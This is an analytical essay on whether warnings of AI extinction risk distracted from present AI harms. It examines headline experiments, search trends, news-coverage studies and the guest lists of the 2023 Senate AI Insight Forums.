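They also concede that the effects could cause some distraction, even if it isn't significant, and that there may be trade-offs between kinds of risk. Their example is training data. People who worry about biased decisions may want developers to spend their time removing prejudice and abuse from the data, while people who worry about loss of control may think this would do nothing to prevent it. A developer with one team of engineers could not fully satisfy both.

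Swoboda and colleagues base much of their verdict on a single blog post from December 2023. They cite it for the claims that concern about extinction may increase attention to other risks, that policy and public debate have not ignored present harms, and that interest in AI ethics and funding for it have grown or held steady. The post's author, Uuk, works in AI governance, admits to being closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp, and considers each piece of evidence weak by itself but the whole compelling. The rest of the paper's evidence is mostly news reports, a few Californian bills and President Biden's executive order on AI. The shortage of evidence is probably a bigger problem than Uuk's employer.

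### The premise about a bad trade

If both premises are true, the warnings leave less effort for present harms, but it doesn't follow that anybody has done anything wrong. A doctor who leaves a patient with a sprained ankle to treat a heart attack also diverts effort, and nobody objects. To be a complaint, the argument also needs the premise that the effort would have done more good if it had stayed where it was. Swoboda and colleagues leave this premise implicit. In a headline, *Nature* told people to stop talking about doomsday, and facts about newspaper space alone don't justify that instruction.

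Some critics state this premise openly. In Noema, Blake Richards and three colleagues fear that concern about extinction will distract regulators, the public and researchers from "more pressing risks", among them mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. They add that working on these risks would also help to prevent the longer-term dangers. If that is right, diverting effort from present risks is bad even for someone whose main fear is extinction. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender call the catastrophes imaginary, which would make time spent on them a waste whatever it replaced.

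Hanna and Bender's approach makes the missing premise depend on how likely a catastrophe is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same connection in a discussion of longtermism. It argues that doubts about catastrophe from AI affect how immediate harms rank against distant ones, and may also strengthen the case for work on other causes, such as poverty, global health and climate change. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) agrees that finite time and money force people to choose, but argues that wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would be so harmful that those who want to dismiss the risk should have to meet a much higher standard of proof than those who raise it.

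Whether warnings of AI catastrophe have diverted effort from present harms is a separate question from whether such a diversion would be bad. Price and the *Noema* authors could agree on how far the warnings had diverted news coverage, hearings and grants over the past three years, and still disagree about whether that was bad. Conversely, someone who learned that the chance of extinction was one in a billion would know that any diversion had been a waste, but not whether any had occurred.

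### Diversion, shares and trends

Diversion is the amount by which the effort devoted to present harms falls short of what it would have been without the warnings. To calculate it we would have to compare the actual world with one in which ChatGPT, GPT-4 and everything else arrived on the same dates, but nobody warned of catastrophe. Philosophers call this kind of comparison counterfactual, because one of the two worlds never existed:

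*diversion = effort without the warnings − effort with the warnings*

If the result is negative, the warnings have increased the effort spent on present harms, which is crowding in.

People can easily mistake a fall in one concern's share of attention for diversion. Suppose a country's newspapers print 100 articles about AI a month, 80 of them on present harms. Then a chatbot becomes famous, and well-known scientists warn that AI could end humanity. A year later the newspapers print 300 articles about AI a month, 150 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number of articles on them has nearly doubled.

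To show whether the warnings diverted coverage from present harms, we need to compare what the newspapers printed with what they would have printed if the chatbot had become famous and the scientists had kept quiet. A critic of the warnings correctly points out that the share of articles on present harms has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, and a defender correctly replies that their number has risen from 80 to 150, but neither makes this comparison.

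Suppose that with the chatbot alone, newspapers would have printed 250 articles a month, 200 of them on present harms. Then the warnings have diverted 50 articles a month from present harms, even though coverage of those harms has risen by 70. If the chatbot alone would have brought only 150 articles, 120 of them on present harms, then the warnings have added 30 a month, perhaps because reporters who began by covering extinction went on to cover face recognition. The published coverage is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true.

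| | All articles on AI | On present harms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| What happened, with chatbot and warnings | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Chatbot alone, if 50 articles were diverted | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Chatbot alone, if 30 articles were added | 150 | 120 | 80% |

If the chatbot alone would have led to 250 articles, the warnings account for only the last 50 of the 300. Without the warnings, present harms would have kept their 80 per cent share and had 200 articles. They had 150, so the loss is 50. A critic who applies the 80 per cent to all 300 articles expects 240 and overstates the loss as 90. A defender who compares the present with the past finds a gain of 70 and misses the loss.

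Swoboda and colleagues make the defender's mistake when they argue that attention to immediate concerns has not decreased. They avoid it when they discuss investment, where they point out that ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. ChatGPT could also explain why more people took an interest in deepfakes and algorithmic bias, even without any open letters. We should therefore expect interest in present harms to have risen whether the warnings diverted none of it or a moderate amount. Only a very large diversion would have made it fall.

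The blog post they cite tries to allow for this by using Google searches to estimate the effect of interest in extinction separately from the effect of interest in AI as a whole. The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which the author admits is not quite true. But the method at least addresses the right question, and Swoboda and colleagues would have made a better argument by reporting those estimates instead of the trend.

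None of this helps the critics of 2023 much, since most of them offered neither a trend nor a share.

### Estimating what would have happened

Showing that warnings of AI catastrophe divert effort from present harms requires an estimate of what would happen without the warnings. The cleanest way to get one is an experiment that randomly assigns who hears a warning. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments online, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group read none. Because assignment was random, any systematic difference between the groups comes from the headlines. Reading them did not consistently lower people's concern about immediate harms.

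Researchers cannot run such an experiment on a parliament, so they have to look for existing comparisons. They might compare two similar countries whose newspapers gave the extinction statement very different amounts of space, or follow a single country through the spring of 2023. Dates alone cannot show what caused a change, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that the pause letter appeared, and a sudden change in April could be due to either.

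They can also trace a single decision, as Anna, the hypothetical committee employee who accepts the distraction argument, can. If her committee's minutes record superintelligence as the reason it cancelled the inquiry, we can be fairly confident that the inquiry would otherwise have gone ahead. For that committee in that year, this is better evidence than any graph of search interest. But it is one case, and it doesn't show how many other inquiries into present harms began because the extinction statement first got a legislator interested in AI.

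### Where diversion can occur

Diverting effort could mean changing what individuals worry about, what the press reports, what officials put on their agendas, what the law covers, or where public and philanthropic money goes. People on both sides often draw conclusions about one of these from evidence about another.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are about individual worry. In their later surveys, participants rated dangers on scales from 1 to 10 and could give both extinction and bias a ten. A minister's time, unlike these ratings, is limited, so an hour spent on one danger is unavailable for the other. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of treating AI as human. They think the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim about individual minds, but leave open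 what happened to institutions' agendas, funding, the use of expertise and regulators' attention.

The press has a budget that can grow. Editors who find that readers want to know about AI can move reporters from other subjects and publish more. In the invented example, half of the 100 additional articles about other aspects of AI filled new space, and half replaced articles that would have been about present harms. In a medium that could not grow at all, all 100 would have replaced other articles.

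Official agendas come close to having a fixed total. If a committee has twenty days of hearings a year and gives four to superintelligence, some other subject loses four days, but the total doesn't show which. It could equally be fisheries or face recognition, though critics tend to assume it is face recognition. Legislators who have just begun to think about AI may even add a hearing on face recognition, taking more time from subjects such as fisheries.

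Law is different because statutes accumulate. A law about frontier models does not repeal a law about discrimination in hiring. If the warnings have done damage here, it is that a rule was never written, or that a definition was drawn too narrowly to cover the landlord's software. Rules that were never written do not appear in the statute book, so even a long list of laws about present harms cannot show that there would have been no more without the warnings.

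A shift in funding can take years to appear because grants are promised in advance. A foundation that promised a charity three years of funding in 2021 will still be paying in 2023, whatever its board thinks of the pause letter. Its 2023 payments therefore reflect decisions made before the warnings. A change could first appear when the grants come up for renewal, but by then the foundation may also have a new president, a smaller endowment or an interest in some other cause, any of which could explain the change.

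Attention can lead to laws and funding, since public concern is one reason legislators act. But attention and policy can also change separately. A few dozen officials can change a country's priorities after a handful of meetings while opinion polls stay the same. Newspapers may lose interest in automated benefit decisions just as a bill about them reaches its final vote after three years of drafting.

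Anna's inquiry could be cancelled, and Ben, the charity director who rejects the distraction argument, could find a sponsor for his bill, in the same country in the same year. The warnings would then have diverted effort from present harms on the committee's agenda and increased it in the press and perhaps in law. Nobody has a way to weigh a lost inquiry against a gained sponsor, so the question of whether the warnings were a distraction in that country might have no single answer.

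## Does talk of catastrophe use up public attention?

Most critics in 2023 complained that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from present harms. Researchers have tested this claim more directly than any other part of the distraction argument, by showing headlines to thousands of people, tracking Google searches and sorting tens of thousands of news articles. Most of this work concerns what ordinary people think and read, although the critics worried at least as much about politicians.

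### How attention might run out

Only *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the July 2023 *Noema* article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, explained in any detail how the diversion was supposed to work. Three of the four are academics in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president of Google.

They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can consider only so many risks, and funding goes to the problems that society treats as priorities. They consider the obvious reply that people who want extinction to be a priority usually want the more immediate risks to be one too, so society could agree to address them all. They answer that institutions and individuals also have limited attention, much as psychologists who study climate opinion speak of a "finite pool of worry". They add that people take cues from one another about what to attend to,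 so public discussion tends to gather around one subject.

A few scientists' alarm would take up only a few hours of the public's thought if everyone decided independently what to think about, but it could take up much more if editors follow other editors and legislators follow the newspapers. Richards told an interviewer that September that a politician who hears a long list of AI risks will remember only a few of them, and that extinction will certainly be one. In his example, it takes the place of a warning against using biased models in mortgage decisions.

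The four authors also feared that work on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises would suffer. They compared extinction by AI with an asteroid strike. Asteroids have struck before, but governments spend relatively little on preventing another strike because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

They concede that talk of rogue superintelligence could be useful, because it draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. We cannot tell from their model whether this effect, called crowding in, outweighs the diversion of attention from present harms. People who copy one another's interests might all shift their attention from extinction to face recognition.

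Richards and his co-authors also claim that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known risks, while "the converse is not true". This asymmetry doesn't follow from limited attention alone. If a legislator has twenty hours for AI, each hour spent on biased mortgage decisions also leaves one less for extinction risk. The claim depends on their belief that solving today's problems also lowers the long-term danger, which someone who fears a system that resists correction may not share.

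### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants for their three headline experiments through Prolific, an online survey panel. Nobody took part twice. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Besides the group that read about extinction and the control group, each study had a group that read five headlines about immediate risks and another that read five about benefits. Each headline came with the opening lines of an article. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

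Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated capability, meaning how likely AI is to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and what impact it would have if it occurred. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

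The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
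| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and 0.00 means less than 0.005. Researchers usually count a result as significant if P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, and with that many tests, three or four would pass by chance if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted figure corrects for this.

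The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not make people think it was less capable of causing present harms, and in Study 1 they made people think it was more capable of causing them. That looks like crowding in, but the effect was weaker in Study 3 and was not statistically significant after the adjustment.

The exception is the rated impact of immediate risks in Study 2. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten. A critic would have predicted this, since a biased hiring program may seem minor compared with extinction. The unadjusted P value is tiny, but the adjusted one, 0.051, just misses the usual threshold for significance. Adjustment reduces the risk of reporting effects that don't exist, but it also makes a real distraction effect harder to detect,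 so the stricter test favours the claim in the paper's title that the narratives "do not distract".

Study 3 did not replicate the fall. It estimated a rise of 0.11, and the P value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so a true fall of 0.42 among its participants is unlikely. However, Study 3 included no Britons, and its participants rated every statement of each kind, whereas those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. The headlines probably had little effect on how participants rated the impact of present harms, but they could still have modestly lowered the ratings in some groups.

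In Study 3, every group also rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact. The headlines did not make people more worried about extinction than about bias or lost jobs.

Participants read five headlines once and answered a survey immediately, so the results reveal little about the effects of a year of news. Someone who rates present harms at nine may still never read about them again. The researchers used Prolific's panel of people who sign up to take surveys, and balanced the sample for ideology and gender but did not draw it at random from the population. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of stories about extinction. Participants also answered alone, which removed the copying that Richards and his co-authors thought was important. Surveys of individuals also cannot show what parliaments or foundations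 did.

Another difficulty is that the control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that prints a story about extinction may be leaving out one about a wrongful arrest. Suppose stories about present harms increase concern about those harms by half a point, while stories about extinction leave it unchanged. Compared with reading nothing, the extinction stories do not reduce concern. But if a newspaper replaced stories about present harms with stories about extinction, its readers would end up half a point less concerned about present harms. To detect this, we would have to compare the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate risks.

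Hoes's description of the result was more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

### Searches and followers

Searching for something takes a little more effort than rating it, so searches may be a better sign of what holds people's attention. Swoboda and colleagues relied on a December 2023 blog post that used Google search data from January 2022 onwards. Its author, who leans towards the safety camp, looked at searches for five AI ethics researchers and advocates, five organisations, and four subjects such as algorithmic bias and copyright.

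The author assumed a simple causal model in which interest in AI as a whole affects both interest in extinction and interest in each of the fourteen topics, and interest in extinction may also affect interest in each topic. In effect, the method compares times when people were equally curious about AI but not equally curious about extinction. If searches for algorithmic bias were lower at the times when curiosity about extinction was higher, the difference counts as diversion.

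The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a topic's search figures usually vary. A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from its median to about the 62nd percentile. The last column compares the months before and after the surge of interest in extinction.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Change in searches after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
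| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

Only four of the fourteen estimates can be distinguished from zero. They show increases for a person (Bender) and an organisation (the Algorithmic Justice League), and decreases for two subjects ("AI ethics" and copyright). The author named copyright as the one possible exception to the finding that interest in current harms had not fallen, but the estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative, though small.

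Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations even though the model estimates that interest in extinction was holding them down. So interest in a topic can grow even while another topic diverts attention from it, as in the invented newspaper example. But copyright is a poor test, as the author admits, because most people who search for it have no interest in AI.

The result for Bender is also harder to interpret than it looks. When a famous scientist warned of extinction, reporters often went to Bender for a reply, so some of the people searching for her probably wanted to know what she thought of the warning. Interest in that dispute need not lead anyone to care about wrongful arrests. The author checked the model by estimating the effect on well-known safety advocates, who should gain most from interest in extinction. The estimates were 0.3 for Stuart Russell, 0.2 for Max Tegmark,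 and 0.1 each for Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Either the warnings raised interest in Bender more than in any of these four, or the estimates reflect something else.

A single widely read interview could also raise both kinds of search at once, which the model does not account for. The author calls the evidence weak.

Twitter follower counts showed a similar pattern. AI ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before it, and Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender gained a great many around then. These figures count against the idea that the warnings silenced their critics. Like the searches for Bender, however, they do not show that the new followers were interested in present harms. The post's other evidence, on laws and grants, is not about public attention.

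### Which messages move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They consider the extinction risk real and see themselves as part of the AI safety community. They wanted to know which messages would persuade the public to demand regulation.

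Researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using eighteen messages they had written, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered fifteen questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages. Unlike a rating scale, this format does not let people call everything important.

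Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People tended to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest of all, ranking last or second last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written sentence can sharply lower a theme's score. A single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality pulled down the average for mental health in this way. The scores are also relative, so the messages about extinction may have persuaded some people even though they ranked last.

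Whittaker said in 2023 that a ghost story was hijacking attention. That is hard to believe of the general public if people seldom search for the story and rank it below every other theme. But the result gives the critics little support either, because messages about inequality, which is central to their case, also performed poorly. The most effective messages were about lost jobs, which the pause letter had raised, and about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, were much more effective than messages about extinction, so people may be less resistant to the idea of catastrophe than to the idea of losing control of a machine.

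Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people who fear extinction should campaign about AI's effects on jobs and children. They expect this to create demand for regulation that also reduces the risk of extinction. If they are right, the safety camp, which is accused of distracting people from present harms, has a strategic reason to talk about them. A critic could reply that campaigners who treat present harms as a way to win support may lose interest in them once they have the law they wanted.

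Some people feared that warnings of extinction would distract the public from climate change and war. In a June 2025 survey, about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The warnings had not pushed those problems aside in the public's mind two years after the statement on AI extinction risk, although the survey does not show whether people would have ranked them higher still without it.

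They also cite research showing that when the public cares little about an issue, officials and interest groups mostly decide what happens to it. A story that voters don't care about could then still matter a great deal if the few people who decide believe it. In that case, Richards's example of the forgetful politician would be a better guide to the danger than any survey.

### What the press printed

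Newspapers covered worries about losing control of AI long before ChatGPT. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed thirty years of *New York Times* coverage and found that this concern had grown, along with hope for benefits in health care. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites their analysis and describes the large-scale study of talk about AI as a field that is still relatively small.

The broadest recent study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and classify the negative effects of AI that journalists described in 16,312 articles. An article could fall into several categories. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and election deepfakes, appeared in 50.6 per cent of articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination,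 appeared in 32.9 per cent. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent and environmental risks in 1.86 per cent.

That is about 1,180 articles on existential risk. Even if all of them had replaced articles about present harms, the loss would have been small next to the thousands that did cover such harms. But these are totals for almost three years, so extinction may have had a much larger share of the news in May 2023. The sample includes only articles in English, and the researchers could download only about a quarter of those they wanted, partly because of paywalls. GPT-4o also put about 15 per cent of the summaries that the team checked into a plainly wrong category, and such errors matter most for a category as small as this one. The study classified stories about chatbots explaining how to build biological weapons as content safety, so its figure for existential risk leaves out some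 stories about catastrophe.

A second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), covers six countries and uses different categories, which GPT-4o applied more accurately. Socioeconomic and environmental harms and malicious use received the most coverage, while safety failures, the category that includes dangerous capabilities, made up at most 21.4 per cent of any country's articles. Within that category, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about extinction and left-leaning ones about chatbots that break easily.

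The same outlets disagreed about what counts as a present harm. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1 per cent of right-leaning articles and 24.9 per cent of left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets complained about such things as Google's Gemini drawing the American founding fathers as people of colour, while the left-leaning outlets covered mortgage programs that turn down applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. A count of discrimination stories will therefore include many that the critics of 2023 would not want more of.

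The press has also given AI far more space. According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with especially fast growth after 2022. Coverage of extinction could therefore grow without reducing coverage of face recognition. But these are shares of everything the newspaper printed, so other subjects lost ground, and Richards and his co-authors may have been right to worry about attention to climate change or pandemics. The figures do not show which subjects lost ground, or how much of the growth came from ChatGPT and the stock market rather than the warnings.

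Product news may draw more attention away from stories about present harms than warnings of extinction do. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes research on British newspapers from 2018, in which nearly 60 per cent of the articles about AI concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures predate ChatGPT, but they show that companies were already shaping much of the coverage five years before the extinction statement.

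Richards and his co-authors also worried about researchers' attention, and here the evidence of a shift is stronger. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention direct harms to society, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Silva, a member of Black in AI Safety & Ethics, argues that safety has overshadowed ethics through political influence and money.

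A rising share of safety papers does not show that the number of ethics papers fell, or that it would have been higher without the warnings. Much of what these conferences call safety is about today's chatbots, such as training them to refuse harmful requests, and companies would have paid for that work after ChatGPT whether or not anyone feared extinction. Silva also found only 254 papers about race, 55 per cent of them at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 per cent of the whole collection. The other seven conferences published roughly 115 papers on race in six years, out of more than 67,000.

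## Who was invited to the 2023 hearings, forums and summits

Surveys and news counts provide little evidence about the few dozen officials who set a government's priorities. *Nature*'s editors and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute suspected that talk of catastrophe was determining whom those officials listened to.

Governments publish many of their guest lists, so this claim is easier to check than most of the others. If the critics are right, most seats should have gone to company heads and AI safety researchers and very few to people harmed by AI, especially at events about catastrophe.

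### Washington in May 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior American officials met four guests: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House (2023) attendee list includes no union official, civil rights lawyer or academic.

The timing of the White House meeting with four AI company heads and the wording of the invitation weaken what looks like the critics' best example. The meeting took place almost four weeks before the extinction statement. Axios obtained the invitation and reported in *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023) that the president's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, asked the four to discuss risks in "current and near-term AI development". Officials who said they were concerned with the near term still invited only company heads. The pause letter had been in the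 news for five weeks and may have made the meeting seem more urgent, but the invitation doesn't mention a distant catastrophe.

Ten weeks later Harris met leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) says that they discussed the risks of AI and that she rejected the "false choice" between advancing innovation and protecting the public. The administration met these groups and the companies separately, and it met the companies first.

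On 16 May a Senate judiciary subcommittee publicly questioned three witnesses: Altman, who proposed licences for the most powerful models; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist who had signed the pause letter. The critics would predict roughly this mix of two executives and a signatory, but three people are too few to prove a pattern.

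### The Senate's first forum

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, argued in June that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI and promised a series of closed discussions, the AI Insight Forums. His ten topics included "guarding against doomsday scenarios". The first forum met on 13 September. Fortune (2023) reported that all 100 senators were invited, but not the public, and about two thirds of the Senate came.

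The guest list for Schumer's AI forum caused an argument before the meeting. Schumer called it "balanced and diverse", according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum*, while the advocacy group Fight for the Future wanted more Black, brown, disabled and queer human rights organisations. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* reported that 13 of the 22 guests were chief executives of technology companies and only three were researchers, ethicists or advocates.

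Neither figure matches the names. CDIA's *Topics and Issues*, a list that the credit-reporting industry's trade association took from news accounts, includes nine people who then ran technology companies: Altman, Nadella, Pichai, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Arvind Krishna of IBM, Alex Karp of Palantir and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face. Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Microsoft and Google, bring the total to 11. It reaches 13 only with the heads of two trade associations, one for film studios and one for aerospace manufacturers.

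The Daily Beast also counted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the three researchers, ethicists and advocates. It overlooked Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics and co-founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence. With Clark counted as industry, twelve of the 22 guests came from technology companies or had run one. Adding the two guests from trade associations brings the number from business to fourteen.

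The other eight were these:

- three union presidents: Elizabeth Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation; Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers; and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild;
- two civil rights leaders: Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Janet Murguía of UnidosUS, which represents Latinos;
- two AI ethics researchers: Chowdhury and Deborah Raji;
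- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who campaigns against the harmful effects of social media and AI.

Business had nearly two thirds of the seats at the first session, and Raji was the only guest from a university. Lazzaro's (2023) claim in a Fortune newsletter that only powerful technology executives attended is far from accurate, but Schumer's description is not right either. Raji complained on X about how few researchers and academics there were. Murguía told Axios that she was going because the perspective of communities of colour is too often "brought in after something's been developed, designed or written".

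Senators could submit questions to the guests only in writing. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that billionaires wanted to lobby Congress with "no questions asked", and Josh Hawley, a Republican, said it was ridiculous to let monopolists tell senators how to regulate them. Their objections concerned money and secrecy, and would have applied equally to a forum on another subject.

### The other eight forums

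The guest lists changed a great deal after September. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), compiled for the news site Tech Policy Press, lists the guests for the rest of the series. The table combines these names with the CDIA's list for the first forum. "Business" covers everyone listed under a company, investment firm, consultancy, law firm or trade association, plus Gates and Schmidt.

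| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Business | Unions | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session | 22 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
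| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 December | Doomsday scenarios | 17 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| All | | | 165 | 74 | 16 | 75 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The nine business guests at the fourth forum include Margaret Mitchell, who then worked for the AI company Hugging Face, and Cathy O'Neil, who runs a firm that audits algorithms. Neither was there to defend the industry. Miller sorted people slightly differently and counted 44 from industry in the first six forums, one fewer than the table. On either count, business had 45 per cent of the seats over the whole series and 42 per cent in the forums after the first.

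Several critics of the catastrophe warnings took part in the forums. Mitchell, who co-wrote DAIR's reply to the pause letter, attended the fourth forum with Arvind Narayanan, who had said that the letter made existing harms harder to tackle. The second forum included Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both worked on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 document on discrimination, privacy and other harms of automated systems. Max Tegmark, whose institute published the pause letter, also attended the second forum. The fourth forum, held two days after a White House order on AI, covered civil rights law, hiring, housing and face recognition. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University said that the order had not affected the discussion at all.

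An invitation didn't guarantee much time to speak. The fourth forum gave sixteen people two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each, and they did not share the time equally. Several people in the room told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police, spoke a good deal. He reportedly talked about identifying Russian soldiers in Ukraine and finding child predators. A labour leader replied that employers and police also use such software to watch workers and unmask protesters. Nobody on the list had been wrongly arrested because of face recognition. Mitchell wrote "EVERYTHING" when asked which other topics she would have liked to discuss. Dominique Harrison, who works on racial equity, wanted to say more about banks that use biased lending models but ran out of time.

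The later forums also had a much smaller audience. More than 65 senators heard the executives in September, while the forums of 1 November drew mostly staff because the senators had votes on a spending package. An attendee told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*) that about ten senators besides the four hosts came to the second session. The industry therefore had its largest share of the seats at the forum that most of the Senate attended. Venkatasubramanian had complained about this in September, saying that "[the] tone is set by the first forum". Mike Capps, a software executive who attended the seventh forum, was more positive in Lazzaro's newsletter, saying that by the end the guests included "a lot of folks who do real work."

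### The doomsday forum

The eighth forum, on 6 December, is the best test of the critics' claim, because catastrophe was its official subject. Schumer opened it by asking each of the seventeen guests to state, in thirty seconds, their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a disaster from artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work. One participant told Axios that the question was "kind of surreal" (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023), and some refused to answer.

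Business had seven of the seventeen seats, or 41 per cent, slightly below its average for the series. It had a bigger share at the forums on national security, copyright and high-impact uses. The subject seems to have affected which academics came. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell attended, as did Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Apart from Tegmark, the other lists contain hardly anyone known mainly for warning about loss of control. The critics were right that a catastrophic frame brings in safety researchers but, at least in this series, wrong to expect it to bring in more executives too.

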